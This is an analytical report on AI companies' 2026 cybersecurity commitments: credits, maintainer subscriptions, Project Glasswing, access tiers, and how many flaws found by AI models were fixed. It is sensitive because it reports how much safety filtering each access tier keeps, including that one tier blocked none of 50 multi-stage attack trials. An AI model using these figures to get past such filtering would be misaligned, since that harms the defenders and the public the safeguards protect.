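Reading ten million tokens of code once would cost $250. A serious search for flaws costs far more because the model rereads the code many times, tests suspected flaws and writes exploits. The $100 million in credits is still a large budget. Split equally, it would give the roughly 50 original participants $2 million each, or about $500,000 each if the 150 organizations that joined in June drew on the same credits.

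These sums are maximums. Anthropic promised "up to" $100 million, so it would keep its promise even if it awarded only a tenth of that. The credits also applied to a research preview with no fixed length, so Anthropic could end the free period before anyone reached the limit. Neither would be dishonest, because Anthropic did not commit to giving the full $100 million.

Anthropic did not say how it would divide the credits either. The launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which can afford their own scans, so a dollar of credits probably adds more security work at an open-source foundation than at one of these companies. In August Anthropic said it had provided credits to the open-source security foundations in Glasswing, but did not say how much. Its Glasswing page still had no figure for total credits used after an October update. The update also does not explain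 what happens to unused credits when members move to the new access tier.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) gives a more useful account of what donated model use can do. It describes how the foundation's staff scanned 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August.

Before the scans, committees from 75 Apache projects wrote threat models, which describe what a project must protect, what it trusts and what it leaves to whoever runs the software. Apache's security team checked each threat model before using it. Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the AI model did less work to rediscover decisions the project had already documented.

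According to the foundation, the scans found critical flaws with few false alarms, and each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Staff then sent the findings privately to the projects in order of priority. The post describes the repairs as underway but doesn't give the number of findings or completed fixes. It is good evidence that the donated capacity reached a recipient and produced results, but much weaker evidence of how much safer Apache's software became.

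Apache's experience also shows how credits and cash can work together. Anthropic supplied the model, while Apache's staff and volunteers did the planning and were left to make the repairs. The foundation ran the scans under an initiative that Anthropic's cash had helped to start, but it does not say which expenses the cash covered. It is also unclear whether Anthropic counts the scans toward its $100 million pledge, which was for Mythos Preview, since Apache used a later model.

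When it launched a broader program called the Cyber Mission in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### The Defender Advantage Fund

Anthropic launched this fund on 21 August 2026 with $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers secure their software. It listed three uses: patching current flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and designing software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants to learn what worked. It said it would share details of the first recipients "in the coming weeks".

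By 5 December, fifteen weeks later, two web searches and a news search had found no named recipient. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) covered Anthropic's new security programs on 8 October but did not mention the fund.

Anthropic may have awarded grants privately, and a recipient fixing undisclosed flaws could have good reason to stay quiet for a while. But naming an organization does not reveal which flaws it is working on, and recipients often like to announce an award, as Socket did on the day OpenAI named it. Anthropic loosely promised a date and appears to have missed it, while OpenAI promised no date and took ten weeks to name its first recipients in 2026.

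## Did free access for open-source maintainers reach them and last?

Some maintainers received the free subscriptions that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in early 2026, and both companies were still inviting applications months later. Each subscription lasts six months, with no promise of renewal, and neither company's program pages give the number of people accepted. The two offers of free security scanning changed more. Anthropic stopped mentioning free access to its scanner when it renamed the product. OpenAI had planned to scan projects itself but later offered maintainers a tool they had to apply to use.

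| Offer | Who can get it | What they get | Length | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Open Source (Anthropic) | Maintainers and contributors who pass one of several tests, or who explain why their project matters | Claude Ultra, originally Claude Max 20x | Six months; can reapply | Not stated; limit of 10,000 |
| Claude Code Security (Anthropic) | Open-source maintainers who apply | Free, faster access to a code scanner | Not stated | Not stated |
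| Codex for Open Source (OpenAI) | Core maintainers and people who run widely used projects | ChatGPT Pro; for some, a code scanner and credits | Six months | Not stated |
| Aardvark scanning (OpenAI) | Non-commercial projects that OpenAI selects | Free scans | Not stated | Not stated |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI and Trail of Bits) | Maintainers of selected projects | ChatGPT Pro; for some, a code scanner | Six months | 72 codebases under review; subscriptions not stated |

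### Claude for Open Source

*Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) lists the original plan at $200 a month. At that list price, six months came to $1,200 per person, and $12 million in total if Anthropic filled all 10,000 places.

At first, applicants had to be a main maintainer of a project with at least 5,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) or a million monthly downloads from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. These criteria favored popular projects and JavaScript ones. A little-noticed C library used in thousands of other programs could fail both. However, Anthropic also invited people to apply if they maintained something the ecosystem "quietly depends on".

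Anthropic later widened the eligibility criteria. Its application page, *Thank you for everything you ship*, was still live on 25 November. By then, a maintainer could qualify with 200,000 monthly downloads from any registry or 500 other projects that depended on their code. Listed maintainers at recognized foundations such as Apache could also apply on that basis alone. Applicants still needed a GitHub account at least two years old, even if their project was hosted elsewhere.

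The offer has also outlasted its original deadline. Dataconomy reported in March that applications would close on 30 June, but by the summer FOSS Force found that they would stay open until Anthropic chose to close them. In November, *Now Available* (Krook and Dvoretskyi, 2026) announced free Claude Ultra for maintainers of projects at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running cloud services.

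Anthropic had probably approved fewer than 10,000 people by late November. Under its *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*, the company reviews applications until it reaches the limit or closes the program, and both the 10,000 limit and the application page were still in place then. Anthropic could easily publish more about uptake, because everyone who accepts a subscription permits the company to name them and their projects.

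The earliest subscriptions would have started to expire in late August. Anthropic does not renew them automatically. It can choose to extend them, but it announces no general extension for the first group in the terms or on the application page. When a subscription ends, a recipient who previously had a paid plan goes back to paying for it unless they cancel, and anyone else returns to the free plan. Former recipients can apply for another six months while the program is open, but a second term isn't guaranteed because Anthropic judges them under the criteria in force at the time.

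### ChatGPT Pro for maintainers

OpenAI's offer was worth about the same at launch. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, put ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month and noted that OpenAI had not published exact eligibility thresholds. OpenAI was still inviting applications in August on its offer page, also titled *Codex for Open Source*. Recipients get ChatGPT Pro with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company decides case by case who also gets Codex Security, its code scanner, and gives some projects credits to run its models in their own automated tools.

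OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* allow the company to change or end any benefit at any time, and include no rule about renewing a subscription or applying for a second one. People who joined in March would have reached the end of their six months in September with even less information about renewal than Anthropic's recipients had.

Applicants' accounts are mixed. In June, EvgeniyZh's *Codex for open source* started a discussion of the program on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A maintainer of the database tool Mycli had received a subscription and wrote that OpenAI had asked for nothing in return, "not even a link". The developers of another project, coderunner, had received theirs the day before.

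At least five others in the thread had applied to OpenAI and heard nothing. One of them had also applied to Anthropic without a reply, and listed a project with 5 million monthly downloads. If those downloads came from npm and the applicant was a main maintainer, the project would have passed Anthropic's original test with five times the required downloads. Disappointed applicants may be more likely to post than satisfied ones, so the thread can't show what share of applicants were accepted, but it does show that passing a published threshold may not be enough, which is consistent with Anthropic's terms.

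Applicants who hear nothing cannot tell whether they were refused or are still waiting for a decision. Anthropic contacts only the people it approves, and on its *Codex for Open Source* application form, OpenAI promises an email only to those selected. In a thread of the same name on OpenAI's forum, someone who had applied in June wrote that the support team could not confirm that the application had arrived.

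Accepted maintainers did not always get the full six months either. In the same thread, staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, reported being accepted overnight. But a core developer of Cherry Studio, another open-source project, wrote that on 14 July OpenAI had deactivated the account holding the free subscription. After 13 days and a rejected appeal, the developer still did not know which rule the account had supposedly broken, and asked OpenAI to reissue the remaining months. This is the developer's version, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share.

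Patch the Planet offers the same subscription to the maintainers it selects, alongside help from engineers. On 5 November, Trail of Bits was still taking applications and had 72 codebases under review, compared with 19 projects at the launch on 22 June. It does not say how many maintainers had claimed a subscription. If the first subscriptions began at launch, they will run until about 22 December, so it is too early to know whether OpenAI will renew them. Trail of Bits' list of benefits omits the credits OpenAI promised at launch, but the list may just be a shorter description of the same package.

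### What happened when products changed names

Anthropic first gave maintainers Claude Max 20x and now gives them Claude Ultra. Changing the name in the offer kept maintainers on the higher plan. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* now describes Max as a $100 plan and directs people who need more usage to Ultra. If Anthropic had kept offering "Claude Max" after that change, new recipients would have got a plan costing half as much as the one it advertised in February.

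On 20 February 2026, Anthropic opened its code scanner, Claude Code Security, to some business customers and encouraged open-source maintainers to apply for "free, expedited access" (*Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders*).

The sign-up page did not fit that invitation. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude* reported that testers had to agree to scan only code their company owned, not open-source projects. A maintainer who followed this literally could join the test but not scan the project that had earned them the invitation. Anthropic may have made separate arrangements for maintainers, or may have reused a form written for businesses.

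Ten weeks later the company renamed the tool Claude Security. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced access for all Enterprise customers and promised it "soon" for the Team and Max plans. The announcement did not mention free access for maintainers, and in June neither did the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

Maintainers in Claude for Open Source had a free Max subscription, so the promise to Max customers could also have given them access. But on 21 August Anthropic still offered the scanner only to Enterprise customers, and charged for scans as ordinary model use. Hundreds of organizations had tried the early version. Some may have been open-source projects that applied for free access and got it, but Anthropic has not said how many. In October it launched a separate opt-in program that scans open-source projects for their maintainers, which may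 meet the same need.

OpenAI's Aardvark changed in a different way. In 2025, *Introducing Aardvark* announced the security agent and a plan to offer "pro-bono scanning" to selected non-commercial open-source projects. OpenAI would have done most of the work of running the tool. In March 2026 the company renamed Aardvark, and *Codex Security now in research preview* described two kinds of help for open source.

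The first was close to the original plan. OpenAI had been scanning the open-source projects it relied on most and reporting serious flaws to their maintainers, which had led to 14 CVEs. But it chose those projects for their importance to OpenAI, and some of them, such as Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, are backed by wealthy companies. The second was Codex for Open Source, which let maintainers apply to run the scanner themselves. vLLM had already used it to find and fix flaws. OpenAI thus kept part of its promise of free scanning, but a small project that OpenAI does not use now has to apply, be approved and have someone available to run the tool.

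Earlier invitations had annoyed some of the people OpenAI hoped to help. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer who posts as gregkh, called one sent to open-source security teams a "sales funnel" with forms they could not fill in without lying. Someone replied that the form, supposedly for non-commercial maintainers, asked for their company's full legal name. Anthropic's sign-up page had the same weakness, because many open-source projects have no company behind them.

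### Subscriptions and the shortage of reviewers

Maintainers have told both OpenAI and Anthropic that they lack time to handle reports. In March, OpenAI wrote that maintainers wanted fewer false alarms because they already had too many poor reports. In May, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to write fixes.

A subscription helps with this only indirectly. It may save time on routine tasks, but the maintainer still has to check the model's work. Trail of Bits quotes one Patch the Planet participant who was more pleased to have an experienced reviewer sort reports and prepare fixes, which no subscription includes.

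The same $1,200 in cash would buy only twelve hours of work from a skilled reviewer who charges $100 an hour, so a maintainer who would use the model every week might reasonably prefer the subscription. The larger difference is that a maintainer could use cash to pay someone else to do the work, while both companies forbid recipients to share their subscriptions. A commenter in EvgeniyZh's thread objected that this is a poor fit for large projects, where maintainers delegate much of their work to contributors who don't have the title of maintainer and so may not qualify for the tool.

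The six-month limit drew more complaints in that thread than anything else about the offer. One commenter thought the subscription could be worse than nothing if a project came to depend on it and then couldn't afford to continue. FOSS Force was more positive, suggesting that maintainers could use the free period to learn which uses of AI work for them. Its example was immudb, a database whose developer, Codenotary, planned to use Claude to find bugs, review code and write regression tests, which check that new changes haven't broken old features. Codenotary is a company and can probably pay $200 a month afterwards if the tool proves useful, but a volunteer might not be able to.

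The time limit also matters more for some tasks than for others. Tests and bug fixes written during the free period keep working after it ends, but new bug reports keep arriving, and maintainers lose the free help with sorting them.

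## What became of the partnerships with defenders?

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partnership for securing critical software, grew from about 50 organizations in April 2026 to about 200 in June. In October Anthropic merged it into a larger program, and Glasswing's members kept their access to the company's strongest hacking models. Anthropic published a progress report halfway to its 90-day deadline but apparently did not follow it with a fuller one on time. OpenAI's vetted-access program also grew, to about 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September. Neither company has published enough for outsiders to tell how many flaws its partners have repaired.

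### Glasswing's growth

Anthropic counted itself among the twelve founding organizations, along with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic did not name the more than 40 others that got access in April, though Tech Brew later reported that the Pentagon was in the program.

In the June expansion, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the program's partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company again published no list, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited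 a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those given access.

Anthropic chose the members, and organizations had spent two months lobbying it for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Oxide Computer Company (2026) announced on 28 July that it was joining, and Anthropic was still adding members in August in collaboration with the US government.

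The same government had interrupted the program in June. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and within a week *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) described a White House shutdown. An export control directive had ordered the company to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations", according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It is unclear when members in other countries got the model back, or whether partners could keep using Mythos Preview in the meantime. The episode shows that a developer can't guarantee access on its own, though Anthropic did not break a promise by obeying the order.

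### The confidentiality rules

At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the program. Anthropic said the participants had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers learned they were members. The rule disadvantaged organizations outside the program. For example, a large bank that found a weakness in widely used software could not freely warn a smaller bank that wasn't a member.

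Anthropic loosened the terms in mid-May. Quartz (2026) reported that the new terms let partners disclose their membership in Glasswing and share findings, tools, code and working methods with regulators, industry groups, maintainers or the public. Partners must still follow the usual norms of coordinated disclosure.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic on 18 May that no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. His letter did not cause the change, because Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. Other critics, however, had already pressed for it.

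The new terms allow partners to share but don't require it. Palo Alto Networks and the browser maker Mozilla did speak publicly, crediting Mythos with finding more flaws than their usual methods would have found.

### The move into the Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had let vetted security teams use the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Glasswing's members were to move into the least restricted tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out the rules.

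| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Also authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Also authorized attacks on critical systems and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
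| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The safeguards block far more in some access tiers than in others. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's own results on a test of multi-stage cyberattacks. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first prompt every time. They stopped the model in 46 of 50 trials with Defense Access and in none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same success rate as without safeguards.

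Glasswing's members therefore kept at least the capability they had and gained access to newer models. They also pay less per token. Mythos 5.2, which verified security teams can now use, starts at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, 68% below the April price of Mythos Preview. A job that reads nine million tokens and writes one million costs $112 at the new price, down from $350. Anthropic hasn't said whether former Glasswing members pay this price from the first token or still have credits to spend.

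In return, they accept conditions. Anthropic keeps data from everyone in the program to watch for misuse, except organizations that already have an exemption. Specialized Access also requires background checks, managed devices and strong login security. The limit of 25 users could be restrictive for a company the size of Microsoft, since every administrator of the account counts toward it and exceeding it suspends access for the whole organization. Anthropic advises giving Specialized Access only to the small group that needs it and putting the rest of the security team on a lower tier.

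This continues Glasswing under another name for existing members, but comes closer to ending it for organizations that hoped to join. Anthropic chose the June group largely because an attack on them would do great harm, but according to the help page, running critical infrastructure now "doesn't by itself qualify" an organization for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and that Red Team Access would block their work. A water utility that might have joined Glasswing in June would now probably get Defense Access, which provides a Mythos model with many more blocks.

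That utility could at least fill in a form and expect an answer within days. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply too. The merger gave a far larger group a weaker version of what Glasswing's members had. This is arguably a better use of the model, because most defenders don't need to stage attacks on a power grid.

The merger also eliminated the group that Anthropic's other promises were about. In April, Anthropic said that Glasswing's partners would share lessons with one another and that it would report the results. The help page for the new program covers eligibility, security controls and billing accounts, but does not commit Anthropic to reporting what members achieve.

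### The report due on 6 July

Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days (by 6 July) on what it had learned and on "the vulnerabilities fixed and improvements made that can be disclosed".

In its update of 22 May, day 45, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, and that most had found hundreds each. It said that Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than its team expected from human testers. It also said the model had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic gave the number of patches for open-source software, but for its partners' software it gave only examples of repairs, such as Mozilla's fixes to Firefox, and no total.

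No second report appears to have come out by the 6 July deadline, and Anthropic's August post about its cyber programs does not mention one. The 2 June post repeated the figure of 10,000 and added that many partners were using the model to write patches. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the company did not update it between 22 May and early September.

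On a lenient reading, Anthropic kept its promise to report within 90 days. The May update came 45 days before the deadline and covers lessons, some fixes and the reasons for withholding the rest. Partners had not finished patching, and details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

Anthropic called the document "an initial update" and said it would provide "much more detail" once patches were in wide use. The document came out six weeks after the first partners started, when few repairs could have been ready to count. Publishing that early met the deadline but left out most of what Anthropic had promised to report.

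The lenient reading is right about the date, but the strict reading is right about the content. Anthropic could have published the number of flaws its partners had fixed by early July without describing any of the flaws. It next published a partner total on 6 October, 92 days after the deadline, and again counted flaws found rather than flaws fixed.

### Recommendations, shared lessons and an independent body

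Anthropic also said it would work with leading security organizations on practical recommendations for the AI era, but it set no deadline. It listed seven subjects the recommendations might cover, including disclosure, software updates, automated patching and standards for regulated industries.

The closest thing to these recommendations so far is a short passage in the May update. Anthropic advised developers to release security fixes faster and help users install them, and advised network defenders to shorten their own testing and turn on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. It referred readers to existing guidance from the American standards agency NIST and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and acknowledged that "the advice below is not new". The advice is sensible, but Anthropic gave it alone, and it covers only two or three of the seven subjects. In June the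 company was still working on best practices for reporting flaws to maintainers. After more than seven months, a strict reader would count the recommendations as undelivered, though a lenient reader could call them pending because Anthropic never said when they would arrive.

Anthropic did better at sharing lessons. In May it began offering qualifying customers' security teams, on request, the tools that it and its partners had built around Mythos Preview. These included reusable instructions for the model, software that directs it through a codebase and sorts its findings, and a program that identifies which parts of a codebase an attacker would target. Cisco went further by publishing a specification for its own evaluation system that anyone can use. The looser confidentiality terms also allowed other partners to do the same.

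Anthropic stopped short of promising an independent body, writing in April that a third-party organization joining the public and private sectors "might be the ideal home" for such work in the medium term. Akrites, the shared security response team launched in June, fits part of that description, but it deals with open-source projects and did not take over Glasswing. Anthropic moved Glasswing into a program that it runs itself, with the US government helping to review applicants for the top tier. The work has so far moved away from independence, although the medium term is far from over.

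### OpenAI's and Meta's programs

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and by September was running vetted access through Daybreak. The approach has outlasted several models.

The September figure of about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces is roughly ten times Glasswing's size in June, but the two are hard to compare. One company can have several workspaces, and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier is more like Anthropic's Defense Access than Glasswing. The figure also counts admissions rather than results. Glasswing's partner totals have weaknesses too, but they give outsiders more to examine.

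Meta made a similar promise in April 2025, when it announced the Llama Defenders Program to give partner organizations a mix of open, early-access and closed security tools. It is unclear whether Meta has reported any results since.

### Why partners' results are hard to see

Partners mostly search their own software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that when Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own code and quietly patches it, nothing appears in Anthropic's public ledger. A flaw in an online service may leave no public trace at all, because the company repairs its own servers, users have nothing to install, and there is usually no reason to issue a CVE. Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs were in systems of this kind.

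Outsiders therefore depend on what Anthropic collects from its partners. The October total came from a survey. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had responded. If that estimate refers to flaws, the total would be at least 645,000. Todd reports that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many they had patched.

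The survey may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it. Partners confirmed their own findings, and two partners that used the same library might both have counted the same flaw. By autumn, the results were also appearing with fewer caveats. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, wrote that readers should not have to take its progress on faith. The foreword then cites more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws without mentioning a survey.

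Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. One would expect such a rise if Glasswing's partners were finding and fixing far more flaws than usual. But defenders were also using other AI models by then, so the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to Glasswing.

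The rise is also small compared with Anthropic's numbers. The company's open-source scanning accounted for 5,500 verified flaws by October. Even if all of those were among the 33,000 serious flaws, partners found at least 27,500 of the serious flaws, or nearly 7,000 a month from April to July. That is about five times the number of serious CVEs that Emberson counted in June. The comparison is rough, since Emberson covered only some organizations, but either most of the partners' flaws never received a CVE or many were still waiting for a fix. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and the published data can't show which is right.

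In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. In August, the host and guest of a podcast by Open Source Security (2026) asked where Glasswing's findings were, since the usual disclosure period had passed. Anthropic had explained in May that details would endanger users who had not yet installed patches. That was a good reason to withhold descriptions of individual flaws, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold how many partners answered the survey or how many repairs they reported. In November, Poireault (2026) covered a critical analysis of the program in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not replied to a request for comment by publication.

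## How many of the flaws found by Anthropic's models have been fixed?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws it had reported to maintainers, or 12.4%. Critics have put the share at about 0.6%, because they count fewer fixes and divide by everything the company's models flagged, including suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Neither figure measures how many flaws maintainers fix given enough time. Of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, the share known to be patched is between 6% and 39%.

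These numbers cover only Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. They exclude flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found in their own code and flaws in Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in those internal systems. The article, published on 30 November, still used the 2 November totals for open source.

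### From candidate to patch

Anthropic overwrites its public dashboard with each update, but a copy of the first version survives. The table compares that copy with the November version.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
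| Reported directly by Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

Most candidates never get past the first row. By November the six security firms that work with Anthropic had reviewed about one in six.

Not every row is a subset of the row above it. Of the 5,087 reported findings, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without the firms' review, and it warns on the dashboard that these may include false positives. The denominator of the 12.4% fix rate may therefore include reports of flaws that don't exist.

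The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had gone out as reviewed reports. The difference was 4,147, up from 1,259 in May. Some of the remaining flaws don't need a report, because someone else had already sent one or because the maintainer is unlikely to act. But Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have lacked the capacity to report.

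Maintainers had responded to 91% of the reports in May and 71% in November. They have had less time to answer the newest reports, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they are losing interest.

The last row counts reported flaws for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Between May and November, Anthropic added 3,491 reports and 532 patches to its totals. The share of reports with a known patch roughly doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%, while the number of reports without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

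The number of candidates that Anthropic had not reported also grew, from 21,423 to 32,879. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years at its early pace to work through the candidates it already had. Many will turn out to be mistakes or repeats, so Anthropic won't have to report them all, but someone still has to check them.

### Changes in what the dashboard counts

Some of the growth in candidates since May comes from changes in scope. The first version covered only flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. The November version also covers Anthropic's other models and includes findings dating back to 1 November 2025. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 14,947 additional candidates came from new scanning and how many from the wider scope.

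Anthropic also changed its rules for reporting flaws. In May, it said that its reviewed reports covered critical- and high-severity flaws, and that it sent unreviewed findings only when maintainers asked for them. By November, it prioritized serious flaws but did not limit its reports to them, and it could skip the review for reasons other than a maintainer's request. The later reports may therefore include more minor flaws, which maintainers have less reason to fix quickly.

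The count of public identifiers is the hardest to compare. In May, 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE or a GitHub advisory. The 733 identifiers in November (230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories) also include some for unpatched flaws. Identifiers also don't match flaws one to one. For example, one advisory for FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, covers three of Anthropic's findings, while one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system has two CVEs.

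Other changes lowered three totals between 2 October and 2 November, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, according to Anthropic's notes. The company had discovered that many of its reports duplicated others, so it stopped counting the duplicates. It also removed some findings that it had withdrawn.

Anthropic said on 8 October that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports, but its November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports. Duplicates may explain the difference. The company's ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, and adding these to the 3,225 gives 4,879. The two figures would agree if nearly all the duplicates had been sent as direct reports. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation, but if it is right, about a third of the nearly 5,000 reports described a flaw that Anthropic had also reported separately.

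### What the ledger of hashes can prove

The dashboard gives totals, and the ledger beside it lists each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. For most of them, Anthropic withholds the project's name and the nature of the flaw, since publishing either could help an attacker. It instead publishes a hash, the short code that lets people check a document later.

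Anthropic writes a structured document about the finding that lists the project, the version and location of the faulty code, the severity ratings, a description and the steps for reproducing the problem. It then runs the document through a standard formula called SHA-3-512 and publishes the result, called a hash. The document also contains a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw. Changing a single character of the document would give a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can run it through the same formula and check that the result matches the hash published earlier.

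Suppose a researcher saved a copy of the ledger in June and Anthropic publishes one of the documents in January. A match would prove that Anthropic had that exact description by June, so the company could not have made the flaw sound worse afterwards or taken the details from someone else's later discovery.

A matching hash would not prove that the flaw was real, that Anthropic had told the maintainer or that anyone had fixed it. Anthropic can compute a hash for a mistaken finding, and it did so for findings that it later withdrew. The ledger also cannot show that Anthropic has listed everything, and on 2 November more than 30,000 candidates had no entry.

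The dates are also weaker evidence than they first appeared. In May, Anthropic wrote that the hashes could prove when it had committed to a finding. By November it was warning that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the date when someone outside the company first saved a copy. Anthropic has often added entries in large batches, so that date could be months after the discovery. Garrity also found that the dates on which Anthropic said it had revealed findings did not match the days when the details appeared.

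Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, and it crosses out incorrect identifiers but leaves them visible. Outsiders know about the 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals only because Anthropic keeps them on display. However, if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger doesn't show why. The finding might have been wrong or already known, or Anthropic might have edited the document, which creates a new hash and a new entry.

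### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has tracked Anthropic's results since April. Anthropic had not published a full list of the CVEs it was responsible for at that time, so Garrity searched the public records. VulnCheck's first count found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and only one explicitly credited Glasswing.

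By 9 November the total had reached 442, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity compiles it from CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own ledger, and reads some advisories by hand to catch credits a search would miss. In June, Garrity found that the ledger gave CVEs for only 14 of its 27 fixed flaws, although all 27 had one. The ledger also left out CVE-2026-4747, the only Mythos CVE that Anthropic had named at launch, but Anthropic had added it by November.

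VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs is nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. The totals could both be right, because VulnCheck counts any CVE it can attribute to Anthropic, while the dashboard covers one program for open-source software. VulnCheck's count is better evidence that the flaws Anthropic found are real, because it rests largely on records that other organizations control. But it doesn't show how many of them have been fixed, since a flaw can get a CVE before it gets a patch.

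VulnCheck considers the total small, at about 63 a month and 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 up to that point. But that comparison gives every CVE equal weight, and a flaw in a library used by billions of devices matters far more than one in an obscure plug-in. It also leaves out thousands of flaws Anthropic has reported that are not yet public.

Garrity also found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws in time, which was the program's purpose. It's impossible to tell which explanation is right without knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had never found these flaws.

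### Why one count has 217 fixes and the other 629

VulnCheck's headline figure for repairs is 217, the number of entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard counts 629 reported flaws that now have a patch. Both figures come from Anthropic. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's analysis with the dashboard and found that the individual numbers were correct, but that using the ledger's status produced a worse repair rate.

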